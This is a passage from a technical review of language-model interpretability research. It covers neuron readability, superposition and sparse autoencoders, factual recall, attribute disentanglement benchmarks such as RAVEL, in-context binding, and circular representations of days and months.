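Cammarata also revisits the image models that had convinced him and others of superposition. He retrained InceptionV1 with architectural changes that later networks had adopted to help deep layers learn. The share of easily interpretable neurons in the last layer rose from almost none to 99–100%, with the same model size and training data. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader categories, such as cars of all kinds, while those in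 the larger versions covered particular kinds of car. If a shortage of neurons forced networks to combine unrelated things, the smaller versions should have had many neurons that did so.

He also withdraws evidence from 2020, when he and his co-authors published a circuit in which a car feature appeared to spread into unrelated dog neurons, supposedly so that later layers could recover it. He now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and that he knows of no other published example.

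### Tests of sparsity, roles and descriptions

The essay is informal, and its main numbers are rough estimates. Its technical companion from Goodfire, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested three ways in which neurons could have been useless as units of analysis. The tests used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them.

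They first tested whether a neuron's weak activations matter, since these are usually the hardest to explain. For every token, they set the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts to zero. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd.

Tigges and colleagues then examined each neuron's role in the network by tracing which earlier neurons drive it and which later neurons use its output. They grouped similar patterns into "modes". Most neurons had either a single mode or one mode that accounted for nearly all the causal effect. For example, one neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

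AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote short descriptions of them. Given only a description, a judge model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also predict strong activations token by token. When Tigges and colleagues removed a neuron and substituted the predicted values, they undid 73% of the repairable damage. New texts written from the descriptions activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

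The 95% is the least impressive of these results because random text is an easy comparison. Few random passages mention Colorado, so even a vague description such as "western American states" would score well. The simulation is a harder test because it has to predict roughly how strong each activation is.

### The "John" neuron

Researchers usually interpret a neuron by looking at the texts that activate it. Shone and Dunlap, both Anthropic fellows, looked instead at what each neuron adds to the residual stream. They read the output vectors with the J-lens, a technique from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that identifies the concepts a model is ready to put into words.

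Their clearest example is neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It is active when the model has to name the password-cracking tool John the Ripper, and also when it has to name John as the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron adds "John" in both cases, but judged by those inputs alone, it looks as arbitrary as the neuron for lipstick and wild boars. An automated description of what activates the neuron didn't mention John.

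This neuron's gate opens only when the up reading is negative, so its meaningful activations are all negative. With an activation of $-3$, for example, it adds $-3\,w_{\text{down}}$. A researcher who checked which words $w_{\text{down}}$ promotes would therefore find the words the neuron suppresses.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most layers, which answers the objection about changing representations. The third objection still partly holds, because they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, though most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact.

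The "John" neuron has one clear output, a name that belongs to several things. This is nearly the opposite of the Golden Gate Bridge feature, which responds to many appearances of one thing. A model could consist entirely of neurons like the "John" neuron and have none that gathered the facets of a concept.

### What the percentages depend on

The 90% and the 1% measure different things. Cammarata's audits count the jobs of a neuron pole, mostly from the texts that activate it, while Shone and Dunlap count what a neuron adds in a particular case. An auditor who looked only at the preceding text could record two unrelated jobs for the "John" neuron. Cammarata describes a similar error with a *Titanic* neuron. Some of its activations looked unrelated because a tool showed only the preceding text, until he and his colleagues noticed that the next word was "boat". It is reasonable to count predicting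 the same word as one job, but doing so makes a high percentage easier to reach.

He also acknowledges that the numbers depend on whether closely related idioms in two languages count as one thing or two, though he doubts that the choice matters much for interpretability. It matters a lot for the question of facets. If a neuron responds to both "kick the bucket" and the Spanish "estirar la pata", which also means to die, one auditor might record a single job and another might record two related jobs. The neuron is good evidence of sharing between languages either way, but the headline percentage doesn't show how many such neurons there are.

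The range of topics a neuron responds to also depends on the activation threshold. According to Cammarata, including weaker activations mostly adds related topics. For example, a neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and people around him, and the *Titanic* neuron to other voyages and steam engines. In small samples that he and his colleagues examined more closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures when only strong activations were considered.

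*Neurons Speak in Ranges* gives a reason to be careful with such thresholds. It reports that even neurons that stand out for one concept also respond to others, but that each concept tends to have its own range of activation strengths, with little overlap. If that holds generally, an audit of only the strongest activations will find one concept per neuron partly because the threshold excludes the others. The ablation by Tigges and colleagues is fairly good evidence against this concern, since the model's performance dropped little when they removed the weak activations. However, a small average drop could hide serious damage to rare uses.

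Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronScope*, report widespread polysemanticity. Their system divides a neuron's activations into several clusters of meaning and revises its explanation of each cluster by checking it against the neuron's behaviour. These explanations matched activations significantly better than ones written in a single pass. Tigges and colleagues also find neurons with several modes, but they call most neurons simple because one mode usually has nearly all the causal effect. Liu and colleagues focus on how many meanings a neuron has, so the two results conflict less than they seem to.

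The term "monosemantic" can be applied loosely. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of MLPs, uses it for specialised neurons that activate predominantly on one cluster of inputs, meaning they score above one half. About 72% of the specialised neurons in its gated networks met this threshold, but the average score of the specialised neurons was only 0.665.

Two replies on LessWrong, an online forum, question how far the Goodfire results generalise. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which texts the results are based on, and whether they would hold for gibberish, jailbreaks or patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. An explanation of a model's internals would be most useful in these situations.

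*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models and measured how many neurons per token each needed to keep its loss from rising more than 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 neurons per token to about 286,000. Even if each of those neurons is easy to describe, nobody could call any one of them the model's representation of what the token is about.

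The post also suggests that the router makes neurons in mixture-of-experts models look more selective than they are. If a router sends mostly place names to one expert, the neurons in that expert will seem to specialise in places. In two such models, sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router made the neurons look almost as selective. inneratom-ai has not yet run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, and Cammarata's 90% figure has yet to be tested.

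### Groups of neurons that can replace each other

Small groups of neurons might hold a concept even if single neurons don't. In a Goodfire demonstration, Qwen3-32B answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar". After researchers removed a group of 18 related neurons, the model answered "Simba". The probability of "Scar" was 0.24 after this removal, compared with 0.91 after they removed 18 random neurons from the same layers.

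In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked how many neurons such a group needs. He used three much smaller models and two-step questions, such as getting from *The Lion King* to Simba and then from Simba to Scar. For each question, he chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). In 28 of 32 cases, the model then preferred the intermediate answer, such as "Simba". Replacing the activations of random neurons never had this effect.

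Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz could test every one. For *The Lion King*, subsets of 4, 8 and 7 neurons were enough to change the answer in the three models. In 17 of the 28 successful cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer. The representation of the intermediate step was therefore often redundant, and finding one group that works doesn't rule out others. Activations from unrelated questions also weakened the correct answer considerably, so part of the effect was disruption.

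A second experiment shows that removing neurons can be a misleading test of what they store. In a small model that answered questions about capital cities, setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect. By the usual standard, this would show that the 12 neurons held knowledge about capitals. But when Yavuz replaced their activations with those from other capital questions, the answers barely changed. The activations were nearly the same for every question, so they could hardly have carried information about a particular capital such as Paris.

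### What is left of superposition and SAEs

Even if each neuron responded to only one concept, the residual stream could still represent concepts in superposition. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 14,336 neurons each, and these roughly 459,000 neurons write into a stream of 4,096 dimensions, so many of their output vectors must overlap. Some of this overlap is harmless because many neurons contribute to the same concept, but probably not all of it is.

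Linsefors (2026, *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*) takes roughly this position. She expects this kind of compression in the residual stream, where space is most needed, but doubts that it occurs among the MLP neurons, because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. She also notes that a method for splitting a model's weights into components yielded fewer active components in the MLP layers than there are neurons.

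Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, still take the older view that neurons are polysemantic. Their main concern is that two components that never interact in practice can still appear strongly connected in the weights, because all components communicate through the same crowded residual stream. This would be true even if each neuron responded to only one concept, so knowing what each neuron does is not enough to tell from the weights how the network combines them.

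If neurons are this readable, SAEs lose one of their main justifications, because people can understand an MLP layer without training a dictionary. The two approaches perform fairly similarly in practical tests. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that single neurons' output vectors steered models about as well as trained methods did. It also found that neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

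The Golden Gate Bridge feature is a direction in the residual stream, which has no neurons of its own. Many neurons may each contribute one aspect of the bridge, such as the city, the type of structure or the word "Golden", without any representing the bridge as a whole.

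## How one vector holds many attributes of an entity

Many neurons add to a single activation vector, so that vector could hold an entity's location, language and history at once. Research on this mostly uses people and cities because their attributes are easy to check.

### From a name to an answer

Given the prompt "Paris is the capital of", a model should answer "France". The standard account of how it produces that answer comes from Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They studied two older models, GPT-2 (48 layers, 1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (28 layers, 6 billion), using about 1,200 factual prompts for each model that it completed correctly.

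First, when a name spans several tokens, attention gathers their information at the last one, such as "Bridge" in "the Golden Gate Bridge". Attention passes information only from earlier tokens to later ones, so only the last token can draw on the whole name. Geva and colleagues didn't measure this step, but it is why they looked for attributes at the last token.

Second, the early and middle layers add attributes to the vector at that token. Geva and colleagues used the logit lens to list the 50 words closest to the vector at each layer, and measured the share that appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. The share rose through the layers to nearly 50%, compared with only 4.1% for the average of the name's starting vectors in GPT-2. Most of the increase came from the early MLP layers. Setting ten consecutive early MLP updates at that token to zero reduced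 the share by about 88%, while doing the same to attention updates reduced it by less than 30%.

Not all of these associated words are attributes. For Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, the top words in GPT-2 included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta", but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok".

Third, attention extracts the requested attribute. Each layer has several attention heads, which work in parallel and can each copy different information. The last token of the prompt first receives information from words such as "is the capital of", and then, in higher layers, from the name. Blocking its attention to the name in those higher layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%, while blocking its attention to the other words, which mattered in earlier layers, lowered it by 35 to 45%. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 prompts, at least one attention update to the last token had the final answer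 as its top word. Just before extraction, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average among the words closest to the name's vector, so the heads were selecting one attribute from many rather than just passing on the most prominent one.

The heads may also supply part of the fact. In 30.2% of the extractions in GPT-2 and 39.3% in GPT-J, Geva and colleagues found a head whose weights linked the name to the answer. For those facts, the vector might only need to identify Paris, and the head could supply "France". But when they gave the heads an early-layer version of the name's vector, extraction fell by up to half. The added attributes therefore matter, though the vector may not contain every fact the model can recall about Paris.

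Some newer models may add attributes through attention layers rather than MLP layers. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) corrupted the subject's name with noise, then restored one component at a time to see which recovered the answer. Early MLP layers had the largest effect in GPT and LLaMA models. In Qwen 2.5 and a DeepSeek model built on it, the earliest attention layers did, though still at the last token of the name. The evidence is mixed. Cutting off those attention layers in a second test had little effect, but setting their output to zero in a third test supported the first result. The four models they discuss in detail have 1 to 1.5 billion parameters.

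### Changing one attribute at a time

A list of related words doesn't show whether the model represents an entity's attributes separately. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) built the *RAVEL* benchmark to test this. It covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, with four to six attributes for each type. The attributes of a city are its country, continent, language, latitude, longitude and time zone. They tested Llama 2 7B, using only entities and prompts that the model handled well, including 800 cities.

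The test combines two runs of the model. In one, it processes "Tokyo is a large city", and the researchers save the vector at the last token of "Tokyo". In the other, it processes "Paris is in the continent of", and they replace part of the vector for Paris with the same part of the vector for Tokyo. If the answer changes from "Europe" to "Asia", that part affects which continent the model names. They then make the same replacement in "People in Paris speak". If that part represents only the continent, the answer should still be "French".

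The Cause score is the proportion of replacements that change the intended attribute to the other entity's value. The Isolation score, or Iso, is the proportion that leave an attribute unchanged when it should stay the same, averaged over the other attributes. The overall score is

$$\text{Disentangle} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{Cause} + \text{Iso}).$$

An intervention that does nothing scores about 0% on Cause and about 100% on Iso. Its overall score of about 50% is the baseline for judging other results.

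The best methods in the benchmark learn which part to replace. Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for a subspace, which is a set of perpendicular directions in activation space. If the rows of a matrix $W$ are those directions, each of length 1, the replacement is

$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{Paris}} + W^{\top}W\,(h_{\text{Tokyo}} - h_{\text{Paris}}).$$

This gives Paris the coordinates of Tokyo along the chosen directions and keeps everything perpendicular to them unchanged. DAS starts with random directions, makes the replacement, and checks how much probability the model gives to "Asia". It then adjusts the directions to raise that probability, and repeats this over many pairs of cities. The language model's weights stay fixed.

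DAS has no reason to protect the other attributes. Huang and colleagues therefore introduced multi-task DAS (MDAS), which also penalises directions that change the answers to questions about other attributes. If $\mathcal{L}_{\text{Cause}}$ is the loss for failing to change the continent, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{Iso}}^{(j)}$ the loss for disturbing another attribute $j$, MDAS minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Cause}} + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathcal{L}_{\text{Iso}}^{(j)},$$

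where $m$ is the number of other attributes. For cities, $m$ is 5.

### An example with country and language

Suppose activation vectors have only two dimensions, and later heads read the country along direction $u$ and the language along direction $v$. A reading near 1 means France along $u$ or French along $v$, and a reading near 3 means Japan or Japanese.

If the directions are perpendicular, with $u = (1, 0)$ and $v = (0, 1)$, then Paris is $(1, 1)$ and Tokyo is $(3, 3)$. Replacing Paris's country coordinate with Tokyo's gives $(3, 1)$. The model then outputs Japan as the country of Paris but still outputs French as its language, so both scores are perfect.

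Now let the directions overlap, with $v = (0.6, 0.8)$, about 53 degrees from $u$. To have the same readings as before, Paris has to be $(1, 0.5)$ and Tokyo $(3, 1.5)$. Swapping the country coordinate gives $(3, 0.5)$, and the language reading becomes

$$0.6 \times 3 + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 2.2.$$

This is closer to 3 than to 1, so the language changes to Japanese as well, although the intervention only targeted the country.

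Swapping along a direction perpendicular to $v$, such as $(0.8, -0.6)$, would preserve the language. Paris has the coordinate 0.5 along that direction and Tokyo has 1.5, so the swap gives $(1, 0.5) + (0.8, -0.6) = (1.8, -0.1)$. The language reading is still 1, so Iso is perfect again, but the country reading rises only to 1.8, which is closer to France than to Japan, so Cause falls to zero. This trade-off arises in MDAS whenever the directions for two attributes overlap, though a vector with 4,096 dimensions leaves more room for compromise.

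### How separable the attributes were

Huang and colleagues tested each method both on entities and on prompt wordings that it had not encountered in training. These are the Disentangle scores, averaged over the five types of entity:

| What the method replaces | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| The whole vector | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Selected SAE features | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Directions from a linear probe | 48.8% | 50.9% |
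| Subspace from DAS | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| Subspace from MDAS | 60.1% | 65.6% |

Only the last two rows are clearly above 50%, the score for doing nothing. Scores also vary widely between types of entity, which the averages don't show. For new cities, DAS had a Cause score of 73.0% and an Iso score of 51.3%. MDAS lowered Cause to 57.1% but raised Iso to 89.8%, which is good evidence that Llama 2 keeps the attributes of cities at least partly separate.

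The results for verbs were very different. For the past tense of new verbs, DAS had a Cause score of 92.0% and an Iso score of 11.9%, so it replaced nearly everything about the verb. MDAS had a Cause score of 1.2% and an Iso score of 88.4%, so it replaced almost nothing. The past tense of "seal" is hardly a separate fact about the verb, since most of "sealed" is the verb itself. The vector may therefore have no past-tense component that can be replaced on its own.

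The separation also developed over several layers. For a city's country, Iso rose from about 50% at layer 8 to 80% at layer 16, halfway through the model. Huang and colleagues tried subspaces of 32 to 2,048 dimensions, and large ones, such as 512 or 2,048, worked best for most attributes. So the "country" part of Paris, as these methods find it, spans far more than one direction.

### Whether leakage is a defect

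When Huang and colleagues used DAS to change a city's continent, the time zone also changed 62% of the time. This could be due to a fault in the method or a real dependence between the two attributes.

Part of it comes from the way the benchmark writes time zones. Most labels begin with a continent, as in "Asia/Shanghai" and "Europe/Moscow", so if the continent of Paris becomes Asia, a label beginning with "Europe" no longer fits. Geography creates similar dependencies. A city in Japan must be in Asia, so a model that answered consistently after a change of country would also change the continent. RAVEL would count this as a failure of isolation, although a person who imagined Paris in Japan would make the same inference.

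However, Llama 2 doesn't always work out the time zone from the continent. If it did, no subspace could change one without the other. MDAS changed the continent of new cities in 69.2% of cases and left the other attributes alone in 92.1%. DAS had changed the continent more often (86.4%) but left the other attributes alone in only 67.3% of cases. Much of DAS's leakage therefore came from a subspace that included more than it needed to.

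All five supervised methods had trouble separating latitude from longitude, even though knowing one reveals little about the other. Both are numbers in the same format, so the model may use some of the same directions for both, or treat position as one feature with several dimensions. Language was also hard to separate from country, but not from continent.

Leakage can happen even when the concepts are unrelated. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated sentences that varied in voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. In two small models, they then steered the SAE feature that best matched each property. Most features responded to only one property, but steering one feature often changed several properties. With a standard type of SAE in Gemma 2 2B, the effect on the intended property was on average only about a quarter of the combined effect on the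 unrelated ones. Steering two features together had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, so the leakage came from each feature having several effects of its own, not from interference between features.

These interventions used five times the feature's highest normal activation, which may have caused some of the side effects. But the result still means that leakage in RAVEL isn't enough to show that a model has learned a real dependence between attributes. A better test would compare attribute pairs where one implies the other with pairs that merely tend to occur together.

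### Newer methods and models

*HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) improved on the 2024 RAVEL scores. It trained a second network to choose both the tokens and the subspace for each attribute. On Llama 3 8B, the method reached an average Disentangle score of 84.7%, compared with 76.0% for MDAS. The network chose more than one token 53% of the time, which suggests that the last token of a name doesn't always hold all of the entity's attributes.

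Part of this improvement may come from the method's flexibility rather than a better account of the model. For city names of three tokens, HyperDAS usually took the attribute from the last token of one name but inserted it at the second-to-last token of the other. A method that had found where the model stores the attribute should read and write it in the same place. A version that treated both names alike scored 76.9%, barely above MDAS. Sun and colleagues warn that a powerful method can insert new information into a model instead of finding what is already there, and they designed several restrictions to prevent this.

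*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a broader benchmark that includes a smaller version of RAVEL. It tests the country, continent and language of cities in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. In the best layers, DAS had the intended result 83 to 85% of the time for continents, about 70% for languages and 64 to 67% for countries. Half the prompts asked about the attribute under test, so doing nothing would again score about 50%. SAE features did no better overall than the raw coordinates of the vector. An SAE can find a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge and still divide a city's attributes in a way that doesn't match how the model uses them.

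All these methods assume that an attribute occupies a flat subspace. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that methods allowing non-linear transformations did substantially better in a later competition on the same benchmark. Attributes may have a more complicated shape than DAS can capture, but the scores could also be higher because a more flexible method has more opportunity to insert information.

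### Attributes that appear only in the prompt

A model learns during training that Paris is in France, but it can also use facts that first appear in a prompt. For example, a prompt may include the facts that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, followed by the question of where Bob lives. To answer "Bangkok", the model has to keep track of which country belongs to which person. The vector for "Alice" can't contain "France", because "France" comes later in the text.

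Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that the model attaches matching tags, called binding IDs, to each person and their country. They tested this mainly on a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model. When they replaced the vectors at "France" with those for a country from another prompt, the model assigned the new country to Alice. When they changed the position information so that the countries appeared to have swapped places, the answers barely changed. The vectors themselves therefore held the connection, regardless of their position.

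They also found that the tags combine with the content by simple addition. If $f(a)$ represents the country $a$ and $b(k)$ is the tag for pair $k$, the activation at the country is approximately

$$f(a) + b(k).$$

Feng and Steinhardt subtracted the average activation for the first country in a prompt from the average for the second, which cancels out the content and leaves the difference between their tags, $b(2) - b(1)$. They then added this difference to the first country's activation and subtracted it from the second's, which should exchange the tags. Accuracy fell from 99–100% to 0–3%, because the model now gave Alice's city for Bob and Bob's for Alice. Exchanging the people's tags as well brought accuracy back to 97–99%, since the pairs matched again. Using random vectors instead had almost no effect.

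A vector for "France" can hold both the country and a tag that temporarily links it to a person. Feng and Steinhardt found such tags in every sufficiently large model they tested from two families, and tags from one task also worked in others. But they found a question-answering task in which the model did not use the tags.

Later researchers interpreted the tags as order numbers, one for the first pair, another for the second, and so on. This is compatible with the position experiment, which moved the vectors only when they already encoded the order. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) summarises the evidence for this view: the order information forms at the entities' tokens in the middle layers and then moves to the last token of the prompt, where the model uses it to find the answer.

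Order numbers work well for two or three pairs but poorly for long lists. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested nine Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They designed pairs of prompts so that different mechanisms would lead to different answers. One prompt said that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and asked what Tim loves. The other said that Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and asked what Ann loves. They took the vector at the last token of the second prompt, just before the model retrieved the answer, and inserted it into the first.

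If that vector held only an order number, the model would look up the second pair in the first prompt and answer "jam". If it held the name "Ann", the model would answer "ale". If it held a pointer to the word "pie", the model would answer "pie". Gur-Arieh and colleagues call these the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms, and found that models mix all three.

With 20 pairs or groups in the prompt, the positional mechanism dominated for the first and last but accounted for only about 20% of the behaviour in the middle, where models often confused neighbouring groups. The other two mechanisms had more influence there. A formula that combined all three matched the answer probabilities of Gemma 2 2B with a similarity of 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. A formula that used only order scored 0.44, lower than assigning every group the same probability.

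As the researchers added unrelated text between the groups, the lexical mechanism weakened and the positional one became less precise. This may help explain why language models often miss information in the middle of long prompts.

*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) uses the same three-part description of binding.

That paper calls the lexical mechanism the most intuitive of them because the mechanism uses the identity of the entity in the question to find the answer.

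A model needs both kinds of attribute to answer some questions. In an example from *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, three boxes contain an apple, a banana and cherries, and the question is what colour the fruit in box B is. The prompt links the box to the banana, but the model has to recall from training that bananas are yellow.

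## Features that need more than one dimension

A model could represent the days of the week as points on a circle, which needs two dimensions. If it instead placed them along one direction, with Monday at 1 and Sunday at 7, those two days would be as far apart as possible, although they are neighbours. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) searched language models for features that need more than one dimension. They first had to define when a two-dimensional feature is more than a pair of one-dimensional ones.

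### When a feature can be split

Engels and colleagues define a $d$-dimensional feature as a function $f$ that maps each input in some set to a point in $d$-dimensional space. The feature is active on exactly those inputs. For example, a function that maps each number token to its value is a one-dimensional feature, active only on numbers.

A feature is reducible if one can rotate and shift its space so that the coordinates divide into two groups, $a$ and $b$, which are either separable or a mixture. They are separable if they are statistically independent:

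$$p(a,b) = p(a)\,p(b),$$

where $p$ is the probability of each position when the feature is active. The example in the paper is latitude and longitude. Every place has both, but knowing one reveals little about the other, so they count as two features.

The groups are a mixture if some of the inputs use only $a$:

$$p(a,b) = w\,p_1(a)\,\delta(b) + (1-w)\,p_2(a,b).$$

Here $\delta(b)$ means that $b$ is exactly zero, $w$ is the share of inputs where $b$ is zero, and the two parts of the distribution never overlap. Dog breeds are a mixture if each breed has its own direction. A text about a beagle then has a positive beagle coordinate and a poodle coordinate of zero, so the two breeds are separate features that are never active together.

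Days of the week exclude each other just as breeds do, so whether a concept is a mixture depends on how the model arranges its values, not on the kind of concept. If each day had its own perpendicular direction, the days would be a mixture too.

### Measuring how far a feature can be split

Real activations never meet these conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues replaced them with two scores. The separability index is

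$$S(f) = \min I(a;b),$$

where $I$ is the mutual information, the number of bits that one group of coordinates reveals about the other. The minimum is over all rotations. For points around a circle, a horizontal coordinate at its maximum means that the vertical one must be zero, and turning the axes doesn't remove this dependence. A circle therefore has a high index, while two independent properties score zero once the axes line up with them.

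The ε-mixture index is

$$M_\varepsilon(f) = \max_{v,\,c}\; P\!\left(|v\cdot f + c| < \varepsilon\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[(v\cdot f + c)^2\big]}\right).$$

In two dimensions, $v$ and $c$ define a line in the plane. The index is the largest share of points that fit in a narrow band around any such line. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the band extends to a tenth of the points' typical distance from the line. *Notes on Geometry Papers*, a researcher's reading notes, gives the example of a supposed two-dimensional feature that uses one direction on 60% of tokens and a perpendicular one on the other 40%. A band along the first direction contains 60% of the points, so the index is about 0.60, which is high and suggests a mixture.

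Seven equally common days, evenly spaced around a circle, would score 2/7, or about 0.29, because no line passes through more than two of them. Under the strict definition, even these seven points would be a mixture, because two of them lie on a line. Only points spread continuously around the circle would avoid this, which is partly why it matters whether a model represents anything between Monday and Tuesday.

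### Superposition with planes

With these definitions, Engels and colleagues revised the superposition hypothesis. In their multidimensional version, an activation vector for input $t$ is

$$x(t) = \sum_i V_i\, f_i(t),$$

where each $f_i$ is an irreducible feature, only a few features are active at once, and the columns of the matrix $V_i$ span the subspace where the model stores feature $i$. These subspaces are almost perpendicular: for a small number $\delta$, no unit vector in one has a dot product above $\delta$ in size with a unit vector in another. If every $V_i$ has a single column, this is the original hypothesis.

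They also prove that the number of subspaces that fit still grows exponentially with the size of the activation space. However, the exponent in their guaranteed minimum is divided by the square of the features' dimension, so it is a quarter as large for planes as for lines. If the true number is close to that minimum, extra dimensions greatly reduce how many features fit, and training should favour features with as few dimensions as possible. Their upper limit is far higher, so the actual reduction is unknown.

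### Finding the circles

Each entry in an SAE's dictionary is a single direction, so no entry can represent a whole circle. An SAE could cover the circle's plane with two perpendicular directions, but both would have to be active on almost every input, which would increase the sparsity penalty. With more entries, an SAE can instead place many directions around the circle and use only the nearest ones. Engels and colleagues confirmed this by training small SAEs on artificial circles. Because neighbouring directions are similar, grouping entries by similarity should put the entries for a circle in the same group.

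They applied this method to about 25,000 SAE entries from layer 7 of the small version of GPT-2:

1. They sorted the entries into 1,000 clusters by the angles between their directions.
2. For each cluster, they rebuilt the activation vectors using only its entries and left out tokens that activated none of them.
3. They used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variation, to project the rebuilt vectors onto planes.
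4. They inspected about 500 clusters by eye and calculated both indices for all of them.

The days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each had a cluster in which they lay in order around a circle. On a combined score, $(1 - M_\varepsilon) \times S$, days ranked 9th of the 1,000 clusters, months 28th and years 15th. The researchers had already found these circles by eye, so the ranking serves only as a check on the scores. The ranking also depends on how the scores are combined. Under another scheme, days and years ranked 8th and 12th, but months fell to 105th.

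Engels and colleagues measured a separability index of 0.95 bits and a mixture index of 0.475 in the plane where the circle of days was clearest. According to *Notes on Geometry Papers*, most GPT-2 clusters have a separability index below 0.2 and a mixture index above 0.4. The days therefore stand out mainly for their high separability index, which shows that their two coordinates depend on each other. Their mixture index isn't especially low, and is well above the 0.29 of seven evenly spaced points.

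In Mistral 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, a similar search found circles for days and months. On these circles, "weekend" was between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" was between December and January.

### Calendar arithmetic as rotation

A circle would be a convenient way to answer a question such as "What day is two days from Monday?" If the days are evenly spaced, each step is a turn of $360/7 \approx 51.4$ degrees, so two days is a turn of

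$$2 \times \frac{360}{7} \approx 103 \text{ degrees}.$$

Rotating Monday's position, $(1, 0)$, by 103° gives $(\cos 103°, \sin 103°) \approx (-0.22, 0.97)$, the position of Wednesday. The same method works across the end of the week. Friday is at about 206°, and adding six days, or about 309°, gives about 514°. Subtracting a full turn leaves about 154°, the position of Thursday.

Engels and colleagues tested three models on every combination of a starting day and an offset of 1 to 7 days, and every combination of a starting month and an offset of 1 to 12 months.

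| Model | Weekdays correct | Months correct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |

Random guessing would get 7 of 49 right for days and 12 of 144 for months, so GPT-2 did no better than chance, although it represents both days and months in circles. A model can therefore represent days in a circle without being able to calculate with them.

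Mistral's mistakes also fit poorly with simple rotation. It got all seven questions about "seven days from" a given day wrong, although a full turn would lead back to the starting day, which is the correct answer. Of its 18 wrong answers on weekdays, 13 were one day too early.

### Replacing the point on the circle

To find out whether Llama and Mistral use the circles, Engels and colleagues intervened on the activation vector at the token for the starting day or month. They reduced the vectors to their top five principal components and trained a linear probe to map each day to its position on a circle. Then they changed the vector to

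$$x_{\text{new}} = \bar{x} + W^{\top}P^{+}\big(\text{circle}(\text{new day}) - PW\bar{x}\big).$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the average vector over all the prompts, $W$ reduces a vector to the five components, $P$ is the probe, and $P^{+}$ approximately reverses it. If the prompt says "Monday" and the new day is Friday, the new vector has Friday's position on the circle and average values everywhere else. Without the averaging, any other copies of "Monday" that the model holds outside the circle could still affect the answer.

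The researchers measured how far this shifted the model's preference from the original answer to the correct answer for the new day. In the early layers, the effect was almost as large as replacing the entire vector with one from a prompt about the new day, and usually larger than replacing just the five components. The effect faded in later layers, after the model had copied the day to the end of the prompt (around layers 15 to 17).

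This is strong evidence that the position on the circle is enough for the model to identify which day the question is about. It doesn't show that the model stores the day only on the circle, because the intervention removed any other copies.

The probe had been trained to find a circle, so the circle might have been an artifact of that training. Engels and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment in Mistral with the plane from the SAE clusters. At layer 8, the average difference in score between the old answer and the new one was $-2.01$, compared with $-2.58$ for the probe (more negative means a stronger shift to the new answer). When they applied each layer 8 plane at layer 6, the SAE plane still worked ($-2.32$), but the probe's plane had lost its effect.

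In further tests with points inside and outside the circle, Mistral's answer depended mostly on the point's angle rather than its distance from the centre, so the angle appears to encode the day.

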